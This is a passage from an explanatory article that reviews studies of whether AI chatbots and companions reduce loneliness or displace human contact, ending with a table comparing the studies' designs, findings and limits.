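The researchers partly checked this by estimating people's chatbot use between the surveys. They took a weighted average of each person's use at the two surveys and tried different weights. With every weighting, people who used chatbots more tended to have lower well-being, but the link weakened as use at the first survey got more weight. If chatbots slowly wore down people's social lives, one might expect early use to matter more. Or the effects may be short-lived and depend on current use.

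Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Those who did return had begun with lower well-being and less intensive use, so simple comparisons between the surveys are misleading. For example, average agreement with "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" was 4.50 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 3.82 among those who returned, but some of that gap probably existed from the start. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their main analyses for who was likely to return, but no adjustment can show what happened to the heavy users who did not.

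The study's question about contact also covered only in-person meetings. If Ruth stopped calling Dana, who lives in another city, the study would not have recorded it.

### Two weeks without AI

Studies that take AI away from people who already use it avoid many of these problems. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether people had sent messages on ChatGPT from other devices.

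Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who gave up AI for longer would be less lonely about 53 times in 100. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 0.19 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment ended, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

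People without AI also interacted with more people in person and felt they had more social support. The average increase in their time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups grew as the days passed. Those without AI worked about as much as before, and their mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can displace human contact, but it isn't a test of companions. Most participants (84 per cent) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3 per cent of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. A fifth of participants had never used AI for social purposes.

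The human contact that AI displaced may have been small requests for help. After giving up AI for two weeks, about 8 per cent of participants said in written answers that they had turned to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. Others said they had spent less time on their devices or been more present in conversations. About 42 per cent described better social interactions, but just as many noticed little or no change.

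People who spent more time on AI each day did not benefit more from giving it up, which is evidence against the idea that AI displaces contact simply by using up time. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, which suggests that habit matters. For example, someone who has asked an assistant everything for two years may no longer think to ask her sister about soup.

The experiment's design could explain some of the effect. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who had given up AI might have expected to become more sociable or made an effort to. They earned an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the others earned less than $6. In the one-day group, 26 per cent of people dropped out, compared with 14 per cent in the two-week group, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for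 $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

A similar trial with devoted companion users could turn out quite differently, because Ruth would be giving up what comforts her at night rather than a convenient spreadsheet helper. She might call Dana more, or she might just be miserable for two weeks.

### When a companion leads back to people

AI can also increase human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn thinks the preparation helped them work out how to begin. The AI's tendency to be supportive did not affect how people rated the real conversations, even when these went differently from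 the rehearsal.

A companion might have similar effects over a longer period. De Freitas cites a six-week trial he worked on, which tested a well-being app for students. Students who got the app became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who did not. Since the other students got nothing, some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme that promised to help. The trial still suggests that a companion doesn't have to cut people off from others.

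The same companion can both support human contact and displace it. De Freitas also cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a non-profit group. Eighteen per cent had used companions to practise social skills, but a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. Some of those conversations would otherwise have been with a parent or friend, but others might never have happened without the AI, such as when a boy tells it something he is too embarrassed to tell his father.

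If Ruth rehearses a call to her sister with the companion and then makes the call, the companion has supplemented her relationships. But if the rehearsal leaves her feeling that she has already dealt with the problem, she may never call. Providers could find out which happens more often by asking users a week later whether they had the conversation they rehearsed.

### Who gains and who loses

An average effect near zero can result from gains for some people and losses for others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion makes 80 per cent of its users less lonely by 0.05 standard deviations and the other 20 per cent lonelier by 0.20. The gains and losses cancel out, so a trial that reported only the average would find no effect, even though a fifth of users had become lonelier by twice as much as Zhao and colleagues' participants improved.

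In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan expect the losses to fall on people who are already isolated. They describe a "rich-get-richer" pattern. People with strong family ties and friendships tend to use companions to supplement those relationships, for instance by rehearsing a hard conversation. People who are lonely or can't get mental health care are more likely to use companions as a substitute, and may then lose social skills through lack of practice. The researchers' framework, based on earlier research, explains how inequality could grow, but they didn't measure whether it has.

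Research on the early internet found a similar pattern. In 1998, the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported small increases in loneliness and depression among people who had recently gone online. When they followed up with the same households, most of these effects had faded. In a larger second sample, internet use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and with worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. Kraut later worked on the year-long Character.AI study and the ChatGPT experiment. His earlier findings are a good reason to look beyond averages and to expect that the effects of companions may change as people get used to them. The comparison is limited, however, because people in 1990s chat rooms were talking to other people.

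Character.AI users partly fit the pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,131 adults by most of the researchers behind the year-long study. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship, and those who did so reported lower well-being. People with small networks who looked to the chatbots for emotional support also reported lower well-being.

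Confiding in a companion could be harmful if it replaces confiding in people who could help. But people also have more to confide when things are going badly, and a survey taken at one time can't show which of these explains a link between confiding and lower well-being. The year-long study gives some reason to suspect the second, because how much people confided at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

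Many users of AI companions aren't isolated. In the Gallup survey of young people in 16 countries, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. A third had used AI as a companion, and even if everyone without such a friendship was in that group, roughly four in five of the group still had one. Most of these users had therefore not replaced all their friends with AI, though some may have been seeing their friends less.

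Critics and defenders of AI companions disagree most about severely lonely people, the group for which there is the least evidence. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm them, and calls the question urgent. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper meals.

A trial that took companions away from severely lonely people could be dangerous, since some students in the Replika survey said the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Studying people who are waiting for a volunteer visitor would be safer. Researchers could offer an AI companion to half of them at random, then record how lonely everyone felt and whether they still welcomed the visitor when one became available. If those offered the AI turned the visitor away more often, that would be strong evidence of displacement among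 the people it would harm most.

The table sets out what the main studies compared and what each one found.

| Study | Design | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments summarised by De Freitas | Companion compared with a stranger, YouTube, a journal and other activities, for up to a week | Loneliness fell after conversations, but the relief did not build up | Measures relief, not contact with people |
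| Li and colleagues | 296 students randomly assigned to a chatbot, another student or a journal for two weeks | Only texting another student reduced loneliness | Nobody had to choose between the chatbot and a person |
| MIT and OpenAI trial | 981 people randomly assigned to versions of ChatGPT for four weeks | Heavier users were lonelier and socialised less | People chose how much to use it, and no group went without AI |
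| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults randomly assigned to Replika or word games for 21 days | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships | Small, and both activities took the same time |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults surveyed up to four times in a year | Lonelier people used chatbots more; greater use predicted isolation on one of two measures | Exploratory, and other events could explain the links |
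| Zhang and colleagues | 439 Character.AI users surveyed twice, about a year apart | Heavier users saw people less, with a tiny link to well-being through contact | Measured contact only once, at the same time as later use |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users randomly assigned to stop using AI for 14 days or one | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and people had more contact in person | Most used AI for work, not company |
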